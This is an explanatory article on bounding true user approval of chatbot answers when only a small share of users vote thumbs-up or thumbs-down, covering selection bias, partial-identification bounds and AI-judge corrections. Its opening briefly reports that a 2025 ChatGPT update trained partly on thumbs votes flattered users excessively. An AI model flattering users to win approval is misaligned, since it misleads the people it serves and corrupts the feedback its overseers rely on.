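# Bounding true user approval of AI outputs when only some users vote thumbs-up or thumbs-down

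## What does a thumbs-up rate measure when few users vote?

Chat assistants built on large language models usually show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each answer so that users can vote on it. Most users don't vote, but the assistants' developers still use the votes to monitor a product after release, compare versions and sometimes train the next model. In February 2023, after the first week of its AI search, Microsoft described the reception as mostly positive, with "71% of you giving the AI-powered answers a thumbs up" (Search Engine Roundtable, 2023, *Microsoft*). In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update whose training included a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The new version flattered users excessively, and Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* that OpenAI counted the signal among the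 causes.

Microsoft's 71% describes only the people who voted. An operator normally wants to know the share of all answers that satisfied the people who received them. The two figures agree if voters' opinions resemble everyone else's, but there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

### Opinions, votes and verdicts

Three symbols make the difference exact. Each refers to a single output, meaning one answer shown to one user.

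- Y is the user's true opinion: 1 if the user approves of the output and 0 if not, whether or not the user ever expresses it.
- R is 1 if the user voted and 0 if the user stayed silent.
- F is the verdict of a judge, a language model that reads the interaction and returns a label or score, such as "satisfied". The operator can run the judge on everything, so F exists for silent users too, though the judge may get their opinion wrong.

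The approval rate, P(Y=1), is the share of all outputs that their users would approve of if every user voted. The thumbs-up share, P(Y=1 | R=1), is the share of approvals among only the outputs that received a vote. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) sets up the same problem for ratings on any scale from 1 to M, and thumbs votes are the case M = 2.

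These definitions treat each vote as the user's true opinion, so a thumbs-up always means Y=1. They cover only approval, and a user can approve of an answer that is false or dangerous.

### A million outputs

Suppose an assistant produces 1,000,000 outputs and users would approve of 850,000 of them. A user who approves of an output votes with probability 0.4%, and a user who disapproves votes with probability 3%. These numbers are invented.

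| User's opinion | Outputs | Chance of a vote | Votes | Silent users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 850,000 | 0.4% | 3,400 up | 846,600 |
| Displeased | 150,000 | 3% | 4,500 down | 145,500 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.79% | 7,900 | 992,100 |

Of the 7,900 votes, 43% are positive, but true approval is 85%. An operator who reads the thumbs-up share as an approval rate will wrongly conclude that most users dislike the product.

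The size of the error depends on one ratio. Write π(y) for the probability that a user with opinion y votes, and κ for π(0)/π(1), the number of times likelier a displeased user is to vote than a pleased one. Here κ is 3/0.4, or 7.5. The odds of a thumbs-up among voters are then the true odds of approval divided by κ:

P(Y=1 | R=1) / P(Y=0 | R=1) = (1/κ) × P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)

In the example, the true odds are 850,000 to 150,000, or 5.67 to 1. Dividing by 7.5 gives 0.76 to 1, the same ratio as 3,400 to 4,500.

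The overall vote rate does not appear in that equation. If the operator made the buttons more prominent and both kinds of user voted twice as often, 6,800 ups and 9,000 downs would come in, and the share would still be 43%. Extra votes reduce random error, but they leave this gap exactly where it was. So a low vote rate is not what biases the thumbs-up share; the bias comes from the difference between the two vote probabilities. (A low vote rate does harm in another way, because it leaves more opinions unknown.)

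The operator also cannot determine κ from the votes. A product with 43% approval, where pleased and displeased users alike voted with probability 0.79%, would produce the same counts, give or take a few votes. Many other approval rates, between and beyond those of the two products, also fit the votes. Worst-case bounds give the full range by assuming first that every silent user disapproves, then that every one approves.

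### Three ways for an opinion to go missing

Statisticians distinguish three situations by what the gaps in the data depend on.

Opinions are *missing completely at random* when the chance of a vote does not depend on the opinion or on anything else about the user or the output. An operator could ensure this by choosing 1% of outputs at random and getting an answer from every user who received one. κ would then be 1, and the thumbs-up share would estimate approval with only sampling error.

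A weaker condition, confusingly called *missing at random*, holds when the chance of a vote varies with characteristics that the operator has on record but not with opinion among users who share those characteristics. Say half of all outputs go to daily users, who approve of 90% and vote on 2%, and half go to occasional users, who approve of 60% and vote on 0.5%. Within each group, users are equally likely to vote whether or not they approve. True approval is 75%, but 84% of votes are positive because daily users cast four fifths of them. The operator can correct this by computing the share of positive votes within each group and averaging the two shares, weighted by traffic, which gives 75%.

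Frequency of use does affect who responds to surveys. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of AI chat products. Daily users made up 81.4% of those who finished the questionnaire, but only 28.7% of those who gave up partway. Average satisfaction with ChatGPT was 3.83 out of 5 among those who finished and 3.50 among those who gave up. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 20 of those who gave up had rated ChatGPT, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

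Opinions are *missing not at random* when the opinion itself still affects the chance of a vote after the operator has accounted for everything on record. For example, suppose two developers with the same job and habits ask for the same function. One gets broken code and clicks thumbs-down, while the other gets working code and uses it without voting. Reweighting by job or habits can't correct for this, because the two differ only in whether their code worked, which the operator didn't record. Opinions in the million-output example are also missing not at random. Votes and user records alone can't show whether opinions are missing at random or not at random, because checking would require the opinions of users who didn't vote.

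### How often users vote

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) gives the clearest recent figure, from a sample of 372 developers who regularly used a coding assistant inside Google and were followed for nine weeks in the spring of 2025. They voted on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, so the invented 0.79% above is in a realistic range. *From Metrics to Meaning*, by Zhao, Patterson and colleagues, reports higher rates for a production chatbot at Amazon, with votes on 4.1% of questions in February 2025 (58 of 1,413) and 3.2% in March (212 of 6,616).

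Older research deployments had similar or slightly higher vote rates. For the larger version of Meta's public chatbot, *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports likes on 4.0% of turns and dislikes, summed over the reasons users gave, on about 3%. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports thumbs-up on 2.6% of bot messages and thumbs-down on 2.2%. In that deployment, 31% of users had voted at least once, and 19% of conversations contained a vote. The Google figures also differ by unit, though by less, with votes in 2% of conversations but on 0.6% of turns. Because the rate depends on the unit, "vote rate" here always means the rate per output.

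Many users probably don't vote for reasons unrelated to their opinion of the output. Nam and colleagues attribute missing votes to users' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. Frik and colleagues examined feedback tools in 32 generative AI products and found that users often had trouble finding them. If these were the only causes, pleased and displeased users would skip voting at the same rate, and κ would stay at 1.

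### Who votes

The thumbs-up share varies widely between products. At Amazon, 83% of the February votes and 85% of the March votes were negative, while BlenderBot's votes split nearly evenly. On Claude.ai, 79.8% of votes were positive across 563,612 interactions that users had voted on between October 2024 and November 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). Claude's users may have been that much happier than the users of Amazon's chatbot, or frustrated people at Amazon may have voted while contented ones did not. The vote shares are consistent with either explanation or any mixture of the two.

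People who work with such data mostly expect users with strong feelings to vote more often. According to *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025), satisfied and dissatisfied users click a feedback button more often than neutral ones, and asking users directly introduces another bias because the request encourages some and annoys others. Chen and colleagues, citing Hu and colleagues (2017), describe the same pattern in online product reviews, where customers with extreme opinions are the most likely to write. They contrast this with earnings surveys, where people at the two extremes of the distribution are the least likely to answer.

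A thumbs-up share depends more on which extreme dominates the votes. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) argues that users respond when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks, and cites a deployment with a naive quality score of 34% and a corrected score of 83%. That gap is close to the one in the million-output example, although the 83% is an estimate that depends on the correction. OpenAI said of its own votes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong (quoted in Willison, 2025).

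Nam and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They had a language model rate the sentiment of developers' follow-up messages, and it rated about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive. They suggest that users have to complain to get a better answer but don't have to say thank you. The asymmetry may be weaker for votes, because a thumbs-down does not repair the answer. Still, it seems right that displeased users are more likely to respond, to the extent that they have more to gain from it.

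This evidence supports the claim that κ differs from 1 in many products, but it doesn't establish κ's value. Measuring κ would require the opinions of a representative sample of users who didn't vote. Without them, we may not even know whether κ is above or below 1. For example, the user votes on Claude are compatible with pleased users voting more readily than displeased ones.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. The monthly thumbs-up share on Claude.ai rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July 2025. In odds, that is a rise from 2.68 to 5.13, a factor of 1.92. Claude may well have improved, but a fall in κ to just over half its earlier value would have produced the whole rise with no change in approval. Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing absolute rates in these data with rates in general traffic, but consider trends within the data informative. For the thumbs-up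 share, that holds only if the relative readiness of pleased and displeased users to vote stayed roughly constant. They raise one way it could have changed, at least for the mix of interactions that attract votes: feedback about basic failures may disappear as models improve.

At Amazon, Zhao and colleagues got opposite results from two methods of testing whether a model update had pleased users. When they compared votes before and after the update, they found a significant improvement across all questions. They then trained a model to predict votes from six automated quality scores and applied it to silent users' questions as well, and this estimate showed a significant decline. They regard the second estimate as less biased. It may be, since it covers far more of the traffic, but it assumes that scores relate to opinions in the same way for voters and silent users. This is the missing-at-random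 condition, with the scores as the recorded characteristics, and it fails if two users with identical scores and different opinions vote at different rates.

### Checking votes against a classifier

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest public study of chatbot use, had both user votes and machine verdicts. It ran automated classifiers over a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. One measured user satisfaction, which makes it a judge in the sense used here. National Review quotes the study's finding that "Asking" messages, in which people seek information or advice, rate higher in quality than other messages both by the classifier and by direct user feedback.

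This agreement is only about the ordering, since two measures can both rank Asking above other uses while one puts overall approval at 50% and the other at 90%. The ordering among votes is also reliable only if κ is similar across types of message. It could easily differ, because someone whose code fails to run has a more definite grievance than someone who got mediocre advice.

Human raters do not settle the matter either. The classifiers were validated on 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* points out how little the human raters agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement unrelated to the ratio κ above, is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.46 for conversation topic and 0.13 for interaction quality. Kappa can be low when nearly every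 case belongs to one category, even if raters mostly give the same label, so 0.13 need not mean that they were guessing. But it gives little reason to treat their labels as the truth about what users thought.

Raters do better on a narrower question. Two researchers in the Google study labelled the sentiment of developers' messages in the context of the conversation and reached a kappa of 0.72. Unlike a message's sentiment, a user's satisfaction often isn't visible in the text, and the user may have reasons for it that no transcript contains. When crowdworkers reviewed votes from the smaller *BlenderBot 3* model, they disagreed with 30% of the likes and 21% of the dislikes. If Y is the user's own opinion, those disagreements are not evidence that the users voted wrongly.

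## What can be concluded from the votes alone?

The votes in the million-output example fit many approval rates, but not every rate. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, showed in 1989 how to find the limits in problems of this kind. The calculation starts from an identity that holds in any population:

P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 | R=1) × P(R=1) + P(Y=1 | R=0) × P(R=0)

Overall approval is the average of approval among voters and approval among silent users, weighted by the share of outputs that went to each. The operator can count every part of this average except P(Y=1 | R=0), the approval rate among silent users, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If it is 0, the 3,400 thumbs-up are the only approvals and overall approval is 0.34%. If it is 1, all 992,100 silent users approve and overall approval is 99.55%. The distance between these worst-case bounds always equals the silent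 share, here 99.21 percentage points.

The bounds are also *sharp*, meaning that no narrower range follows from the same data without further assumptions. For any approval rate p between the bounds, a population in which pleased users vote with probability 0.0034/p and displeased users with probability 0.0045/(1−p) would produce 3,400 ups and 4,500 downs on average. These probabilities are 0.68% and 0.90% for p = 50%, and 0.36% and 9% for p = 95%. Neither probability exceeds 1 inside the bounds, so every such population is possible and no analysis of the votes could rule any of them out.

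In this approach, which economists call *partial identification*, the analyst reports every value compatible with the data and the stated assumptions instead of a single estimate. The *identification interval* is the range that would remain with unlimited data. A larger sample doesn't shrink that interval because the new observations also include missing answers, as Manski explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). With another million outputs, for example, about 992,000 more users would not vote.

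*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the bounds to a New York Times/Siena poll with a response rate of 1.4%, about twice the vote rate in the example. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumption about the people who didn't respond, the estimate is 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. This estimate is the midpoint of the interval, which minimizes the largest possible error but provides almost no information. In the million-output example, the midpoint is 49.9%, and it would be only 50.4% if all 7,900 votes had been thumbs-up.

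A range of 0.34% to 99.55% is useless as an estimate of approval. The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similar calculation for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 Cochran thought the resulting errors were too large to be useful. The bounds are narrower when most people respond. For example, if 80% of users respond and 90% of those approve, true approval is between 72% and 92%. Even the wide range shows that any narrower figure must come from an assumption. Stronger assumptions can narrow the bounds but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski has called the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, therefore recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the bounds.

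### Ratings with several grades

The same reasoning covers a rating from 1 to M. The mean rating is lowest if every silent user would have given a 1 and highest if every silent user would have given an M:

lowest mean = P(R=1) × E[Y | R=1] + P(R=0) × 1

highest mean = P(R=1) × E[Y | R=1] + P(R=0) × M

Here E[Y | R=1] is the average rating among voters. The width of the interval is (M−1) × P(R=0), the range of the scale times the share of users who are silent. If 10% of users rate a product from 1 to 5 and give it 4.2 on average, the true mean is between 1.32 and 4.92. If more than half of users are silent, the median can be any grade.

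Chen and colleagues reach these bounds by a route that makes it easier to add information later. Let w(y) be the number of silent users for each voter with opinion y, which equals 1/π(y) − 1. In the million-output example, the only thing the operator knows about the two values of w is that they must account for all the silent users:

3,400 × w(1) + 4,500 × w(0) = 992,100, with w(1) and w(0) at least 0

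The true values are w(1) = 249 and w(0) = 32.3, but one equation can't determine both. At one extreme, w(0) is 0, so every displeased user voted and each thumbs-up stands for another 292 silent, pleased users. At the other, w(1) is 0 and each thumbs-down stands for another 220 silent, displeased users. With M grades there are M unknowns and still only one equation. Computers can quickly find the highest and lowest approval rates that satisfy such equations by *linear programming*, a standard optimisation method.

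### Why splitting users into groups doesn't help

Calculating the worst-case bounds separately for different kinds of user and then combining them doesn't narrow the overall bounds. Take the earlier example, split evenly between daily users (90% approval, votes on 2% of outputs) and occasional users (60% and 0.5%). The bounds are 1.8% to 99.8% for daily users and 0.3% to 99.8% for occasional users. Averaging them gives 1.05% to 99.8%, the same as the pooled votes, because the two groups together contain the same approvals and the same silent users. Dominitz and Manski likewise conclude that weighting a poll by age, race or education is useless if nothing is known about the views of the people who didn't respond.

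Comparing groups can narrow the bounds if the operator assumes something about how the groups' approval rates relate. For example, if two groups approve at the same rate, that rate must lie within both groups' bounds. Manski gives a medical example in which three clinicians' patients have survival bounds of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If survival is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. With votes as rare as these, the gain is negligible, because the bounds for daily and occasional users still overlap from 1.8% to 99.8%. The assumption would also be false, since the two groups approve at different rates.

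### Assumptions about silent users' opinions

The most direct way to narrow the range is to assume limits on what silent users think. When Dominitz and Manski assumed that between 30% and 70% of a poll's nonrespondents supported Trump, the margin fell from 49.3 points to 19.7. When they assumed instead that support among nonrespondents was 0 to 10 points lower than among respondents, it fell to 5.1.

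These assumptions are hard to defend for votes on AI outputs. Silent users make up over 99% of the total, so assuming their approval rate is nearly the same as assuming the overall rate. If the operator assumes that 50% to 95% of them approve, overall approval is between 49.9% and 94.6%. It is no safer to assume that silent users' approval rate is within 10 points of voters'. That assumption gives a range of 33% to 53%, which misses the true rate of 85% because silent users approve about 42 points more often than voters.

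Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, instead limit the share of missing outcomes that are missing for reasons connected with the outcome. They developed the method for estimating treatment effects, but it also applies to votes. Suppose half of all outputs lack a vote for reasons connected with opinion, while the other silent users approve at the same rate as voters, 43%. Approval is then between 21.5% and 71.5%, which again excludes the true rate of 85%. Users who never noticed the buttons should not be counted among those other silent users, because they resemble users in general rather than voters.

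### Limiting κ

An operator can instead make an assumption about how people vote. The odds of a thumbs-up among voters, as shown earlier, are the true odds of approval divided by κ, the ratio of displeased to pleased users' vote probabilities. Solving for the approval rate p gives:

p = κ × ups / (κ × ups + downs)

The true κ of 7.5 gives 25,500 / (25,500 + 4,500), or 85%. Since p rises with κ, limits on κ translate directly into limits on approval:

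| Assumption | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34% to 99.55% |
| κ is at least 1 | 43% to 99.55% |
| κ is between 1 and 10 | 43% to 88% |
| κ is between 5 and 10 | 79% to 88% |
| κ is 7.5 | 85% |

Assuming only that displeased users are at least as likely to vote as pleased ones removes nearly half of the range of possible approval rates, because the thumbs-up share then becomes a minimum for true approval. A given limit on κ is as informative at a vote rate of 0.8% as at 8%.

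*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) used nearly the same assumption to estimate how many people had Covid-19 early in the pandemic, when few had been tested. If infected people were at least as likely to get tested as everyone else, the infection rate among the tested, corrected for test errors, is an upper bound on the rate in the whole population. With this assumption and a range for test accuracy, Stoye could conclude by mid-April 2020 that the infection fatality rate in Italy was well above that of influenza. Stoye's κ is a ratio of odds instead of probabilities, but the two ratios are close when votes or tests are rare (7.7 and 7.5 in the example).

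Stoye also gives a reason to prefer assumptions about selection. An earlier analysis by Manski and Molinari assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative test results were wrong, so its upper bound on infections could never fall below 40%, whatever the data. An assumption about silent users' approval similarly fixes much of the answer in advance, whereas under a limit on κ, the votes determine where the range lies.

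If the operator can't defend a particular limit, they can use the formula in reverse to find the κ that a conclusion would need. With these votes, approval is above 50% only if κ is above 1.3, above 80% only if κ is above 5.3, and above 90% only if κ is above 11.9. Someone who claims 90% approval is claiming that displeased users are about twelve times as likely to vote as pleased users.

Differences between groups matter here, even though they didn't for the worst-case bounds. In the example with daily and occasional users, κ is 1 within each group. But daily users are happier and more active, so across all users, pleased users vote with probability 1.4% and displeased users with probability 0.8%, which makes the overall κ only 0.57. An operator who assumed that the overall κ was at least 1 would conclude that approval is at least 84%, when it is 75%. Making the assumption within each group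 and averaging the results gives a minimum of 75%, which matches the true value. It is therefore safer to bound κ within groups of similar users than across all users.

For ratings with several grades, the operator can assume a limit on the ratio between the highest and lowest vote probabilities. Suppose 1% of users rate a product, and the shares giving it one to five stars are 30%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 35%. Their average is 3.15, and the worst-case bounds on the true mean are 1.02 and 4.98. If users who would give one rating are at most three times as likely to vote as users who would give any other, the mean is between 2.31 and 3.93. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities* (2017) shows that assumptions about the shape of the distribution can further narrow similar intervals, though a modest assumption narrows them only a little.

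If κ is constant over time, the votes show whether approval rose or fell, but not by how much. During the rise in Claude.ai's thumbs-up share described earlier, approval rose by 10.9 points if κ was 1 throughout, but by only 2.2 points, from 95.3% to 97.5%, if κ was 7.5 throughout.

### What evidence could support a limit?

Displeased chatbot users plausibly vote more readily than satisfied ones, but this pattern doesn't hold for all feedback. Dellarocas and Wood (2008), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, found that eBay traders were more likely to post feedback when satisfied than when dissatisfied. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, allow for the same bias in their model of eBay buyers. If satisfied users of the assistant in the example were also more likely to vote, κ would be below 1 and the 43% would be a maximum.

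eBay differs from a chatbot in an important way. Dellarocas and Wood studied a system in which buyers and sellers rated each other, and their results suggest that traders returned both praise and criticism. A user who clicks thumbs-down on a chatbot has no such retaliation to fear. This makes a κ below 1 less likely, but it also means that their method won't transfer. They learned about silent traders partly from how often one or both partners in a transaction stayed silent, and a chat has only one person who can vote.

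An operator could get a lower limit on κ from records of what happened after an answer. Suppose a coding assistant logs whether its code ran, and 80% of users whose code failed are displeased, compared with 10% of users whose code ran. With the vote probabilities from the example, the first group would vote on 2.48% of outputs and the second on 0.66%, a ratio of 3.8. The true κ must be at least 3.8, because each group's vote rate is a weighted average of π(1) and π(0), and the ratio of two such averages can't exceed the ratio of the probabilities themselves. If the same κ held for the whole product, approval would be at least 74%. The operator wouldn't need to know how many users in each group were displeased, only that failures displease more users than successes do. But the argument requires that a failure affect voting only through the user's opinion, which would be false if, say, people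 whose code fails spend longer on the page and so are more likely to notice the buttons.

Upper limits on κ are harder to find, because logs that separate pleased from displeased users imperfectly always understate it. A survey of randomly chosen users could supply one. Suppose the operator asks 1,000 users about an output, 600 answer, and 510 of those approve. The worst-case bounds on approval are then 51% and 91%, and with 3,400 ups and 4,500 downs these correspond to a κ between 1.4 and 13.4. The survey already bounds approval directly for its own month, so this range for κ is useful only in later months, and only if κ stays the same. A later month with equal numbers of ups and downs would then imply approval between 58% and 93%.

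### Methods that give a single number

Many statistical corrections make stronger assumptions to produce a single approval rate, with a margin of error that can be quite small. For example, treating opinions as missing at random means setting κ to exactly 1 among users with the same recorded characteristics. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible except in ideal randomised experiments.

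The economist James Heckman's 1979 selection model allows opinion and voting to be related. In the version for yes/no opinions, each user has two hidden scores, one for satisfaction and one for inclination to vote, and the two follow a joint normal distribution. The correlation between them serves the same purpose as κ. Vote counts alone can't determine it, because the model has three unknowns (approval, the vote rate and the correlation) and the counts provide only two independent numbers. The analyst has to add user characteristics, ideally including one that affects voting but not opinion, and otherwise rely on the assumed normal distribution. Chen and colleagues point out that such a model's assumptions about how opinions and responses are related may be wrong.

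*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, by Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of Cisco, applies a Bayesian method to thumbs votes. The method sorts interactions by topic and estimates three quantities for each: the share of satisfactory answers, how likely pleased users are to vote, and how likely displeased users are to vote. Morandi and Viswanathan prove that the votes can't determine all three. Each topic yields only two informative numbers, the vote rate and the thumbs-up share, so infinitely many combinations fit equally well. The worst-case bounds are sharp for the same reason. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add *priors*, probability distributions that express what the analyst believes before seeing the data. In their preferred model, they expect pleased users to vote about 7% of the time and displeased users to be about 2.5 times as likely to vote, but the priors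 allow a fair amount of variation around both figures.

They tested the model on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from several language models out of 10. They took 20,000 answers and counted a score of 7 or more as approval, which made the true rate 62.5%. About half of the answers didn't fit any topic, and they discarded these, leaving 10,232 answers in 18 topics. They then simulated the votes. In each topic, pleased users voted with a probability drawn at random between 2% and 12%, and displeased users were κ times likelier to vote, with κ drawn between 1 and a maximum that varied across tests. The table gives the errors in percentage points:

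| Maximum κ | Raw thumbs-up share | Four models with weak priors | Model with informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 to 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 to 26.7 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 22.2 to 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 16.4 to 35.9 | 12.9 |

The informed model's errors of 4 to 13 points are much smaller than those of the alternatives whenever κ varies. But when opinion had no effect on voting, it did worst, because its priors are based on the assumption that displeased users vote more. The errors of 22 to 33 points that Morandi and Viswanathan emphasise for weak priors come from the tests with a maximum κ of 10.

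In 50 repetitions with a maximum κ of 10, the informed model's 95% intervals always contained the true rate, but they were typically 40 points wide. The simplest model gave intervals about 6 points wide, none of which contained the true rate. The two models predicted the votes about equally well, so an operator can't choose between corrections by checking which fits the votes better.

### Can an operator read the priors off a dashboard?

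The informed model succeeded with a prior for pleased users' vote probability centred on 7%, exactly the average of the simulator's range of 2% to 12%. That number is nearly enough by itself to recover the true approval rate. With a maximum κ of 10, about 4.37% of answers received a thumbs-up, and dividing this by 7% gives 62.4%, almost exactly the true rate. The same division works about as well with a maximum of 3 or 30, since κ affects only the number of thumbs-down. The test therefore shows that the method can do well when the analyst already knows roughly how often pleased users vote, but not that an operator could find this out.

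Morandi and Viswanathan argue that an operator could estimate κ from numbers that any feedback dashboard displays. They acknowledge that the dashboard gives the ratio of downs to ups, which is κ × (1−p)/p, not κ itself. To get κ from this ratio, they suggest assuming that p is about 50%. κ is then the ratio of downs to ups, and pleased users' vote probability is twice the rate of thumbs-up.

Setting κ to downs/ups assumes that approval is 50%, because the approval formula then gives 50% for every possible set of votes. In the million-output example, this method gives a κ of 1.3 instead of 7.5. Applied to the paper's own simulated votes with a maximum κ of 10, it would put pleased users' vote probability at 8.7%, not the 7% used in the simulation.

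Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the recipe isn't circular because the priors are wide enough to absorb the error for any approval rate between 30% and 70%, a range they call wider than is reasonable for a commercial product. Wide priors help because they let the model's estimate move away from 50%, but the votes don't determine which way it should move or how far. If true approval were 85%, as in the example, the correct κ would lie nearly three standard deviations from the centre of their prior.

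The corrected score of 83% they claim for the deployment mentioned earlier also falls outside that range. They attribute this score to an earlier description of the method, Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, which shares an author with the newer work. The deployment's raw score of 34% means that thumbs-down votes outnumbered thumbs-up votes by 1.9 to 1. The dashboard recipe would therefore give a κ of 1.9, but κ would have to be about 9.5 for 83% to be right.

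## How does an AI judge's verdict on every output narrow the range?

The worst-case bounds are wide because the operator knows nothing about silent users except their number. An AI judge can label every output good or bad, so the operator also learns how many silent users received each kind. The labels contain errors, so counting the good ones won't give the approval rate. But the judge also labels the outputs that users voted on, and those votes show how its labels relate to opinions. Chen and colleagues combine these two kinds of information in a linear program, which gives a narrower range or a single number, depending on how many opinions and verdicts are possible.

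A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to equations and inequalities that also use only weighted sums of those unknowns. In the worst-case bounds, the unknowns are w(1) and w(0), the numbers of silent users per pleased voter and per displeased voter, and one equation connects them. The possible pairs form a line segment, with the highest and lowest approval rates at its two ends. With more unknowns, the possible values form a many-sided solid, and the extremes can still be found at its corners.

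### One equation per verdict

Let α(f,y) be the share of outputs that have a vote, a verdict f and an opinion y, such as outputs that the judge labelled good and the user gave a thumbs-up. Let β(f) be the share that have verdict f and no vote. The operator can measure both.

To connect them, Chen and colleagues assume an *exclusion restriction*: among users with the same opinion and the same recorded characteristics, the verdict is unrelated to whether they voted. Suppose there are 249 silent pleased users for every pleased voter. Under the exclusion restriction, that ratio is the same among pleased users whose outputs the judge labelled good and among those whose outputs it labelled bad. The number of silent users per voter therefore depends on the opinion but not on the verdict, and α(f,y) × w(y) is the share of outputs with verdict f, opinion y and no vote. Adding these shares over all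 opinions must give the total silent share with that verdict:

Σ_y α(f,y) × w(y) = β(f) for every verdict f, with every w(y) at least 0

The approval rate is also a weighted sum of the unknowns plus a constant:

P(Y=1) = Σ_f α(f,1) × (1 + w(1))

Minimising and maximising this expression under the equations gives the two ends of the identification interval. If users differ in recorded characteristics, the operator solves a separate program for each group and averages the results, weighted by traffic.

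Chen and colleagues defend the exclusion restriction by arguing that users never see the verdict, so it can't influence whether they vote. The restriction can still fail, for instance if the verdict partly reflects how talkative the user is and talkative users vote more.

Without this restriction, the verdict would be no more useful than the split between daily and occasional users, which left the worst-case bounds unchanged. Each verdict would have its own w(1) and w(0), so a two-way verdict would give two equations with four unknowns. The restriction reduces the four unknowns to two.

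Chen and colleagues prove that the interval is sharp. They construct a population from any values w(y) that satisfy the equations. In that population, the share of outputs with verdict f and opinion y is α(f,y) × (1 + w(y)), and users with opinion y vote with probability 1/(1 + w(y)), whatever the verdict. This population obeys the exclusion restriction and produces exactly the votes and verdicts that the operator observed, so the data cannot rule it out. Mixing the solutions at the two ends of the interval produces every approval rate in between.

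### Two opinions give a single answer

Suppose the judge in the million-output example labels as good 80% of the outputs that users approve of and 30% of those they disapprove of. The operator doesn't know these percentages for silent users, but can see the following counts:

| Verdict | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Silent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2,720 | 1,350 | 720,930 |
| Bad | 680 | 3,150 | 271,170 |

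Each row supplies an equation:

2,720 × w(1) + 1,350 × w(0) = 720,930

680 × w(1) + 3,150 × w(0) = 271,170

Multiplying the lower equation by 4 and subtracting the upper one leaves 11,250 × w(0) = 363,750. So w(0) is 32.3, and w(1) is 249. The number of pleased users is 3,400 × 250, or 850,000, and approval is exactly 85%.

Only this pair of values satisfies both equations, so the range of 0.34% to 99.55% shrinks to a single point without any assumption about κ, the ratio of displeased to pleased users' vote probabilities. The operator can also calculate κ from the solution, as (1 + 249) / (1 + 32.3), or 7.5.

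This works for any two-way verdict as long as there are only two opinions and the verdict is associated with the opinion, a property called *relevance*. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2015) state the general result in *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random*. If a judge labelled 60% of outputs good whether or not users approved, its verdict would have no relevance. The two equations would be multiples of each other, leaving only the worst-case bounds.

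The equations can also have no valid solution. If the judge labels 80% of approved outputs and 30% of disapproved outputs as good, it must label between 30% and 80% of silent users' outputs as good. If it labelled 85% of them as good, the equations would require a negative number of displeased silent users, so the exclusion restriction would have to be false, barring sampling error.

### The same answer from the judge's error rates

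Epidemiologists have long used an equivalent calculation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978, and several recent papers apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in a few lines. The outputs labelled good consist of approved outputs that the judge labelled correctly and disapproved ones that it labelled wrongly. With approval rate p, the share labelled good is therefore:

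share labelled good = true-positive rate × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

Here the true-positive rate is the share of approved outputs labelled good, and the false-positive rate is the share of disapproved outputs labelled good. Solving for p gives the form in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026):

p = (share labelled good − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

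In the example, voters reveal both of the judge's error rates. The judge labelled 2,720 of 3,400 thumbs-up outputs good (80%) and 1,350 of 4,500 thumbs-down outputs good (30%). It labelled 72.67% of silent users' outputs good, so those users' approval rate is (72.67 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 85.3%, or 846,600 users. Adding the 3,400 thumbs-up gives 850,000, the same total as before.

The two methods are the same because 3,400 × w(1) and 4,500 × w(0) are the numbers of pleased and displeased silent users. The exclusion restriction lets the operator apply voters' error rates to silent users. In ordinary uses of the correction, such as the one *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, the error rates come from a calibration set, a sample with known true labels. Here the voters serve as the calibration set.

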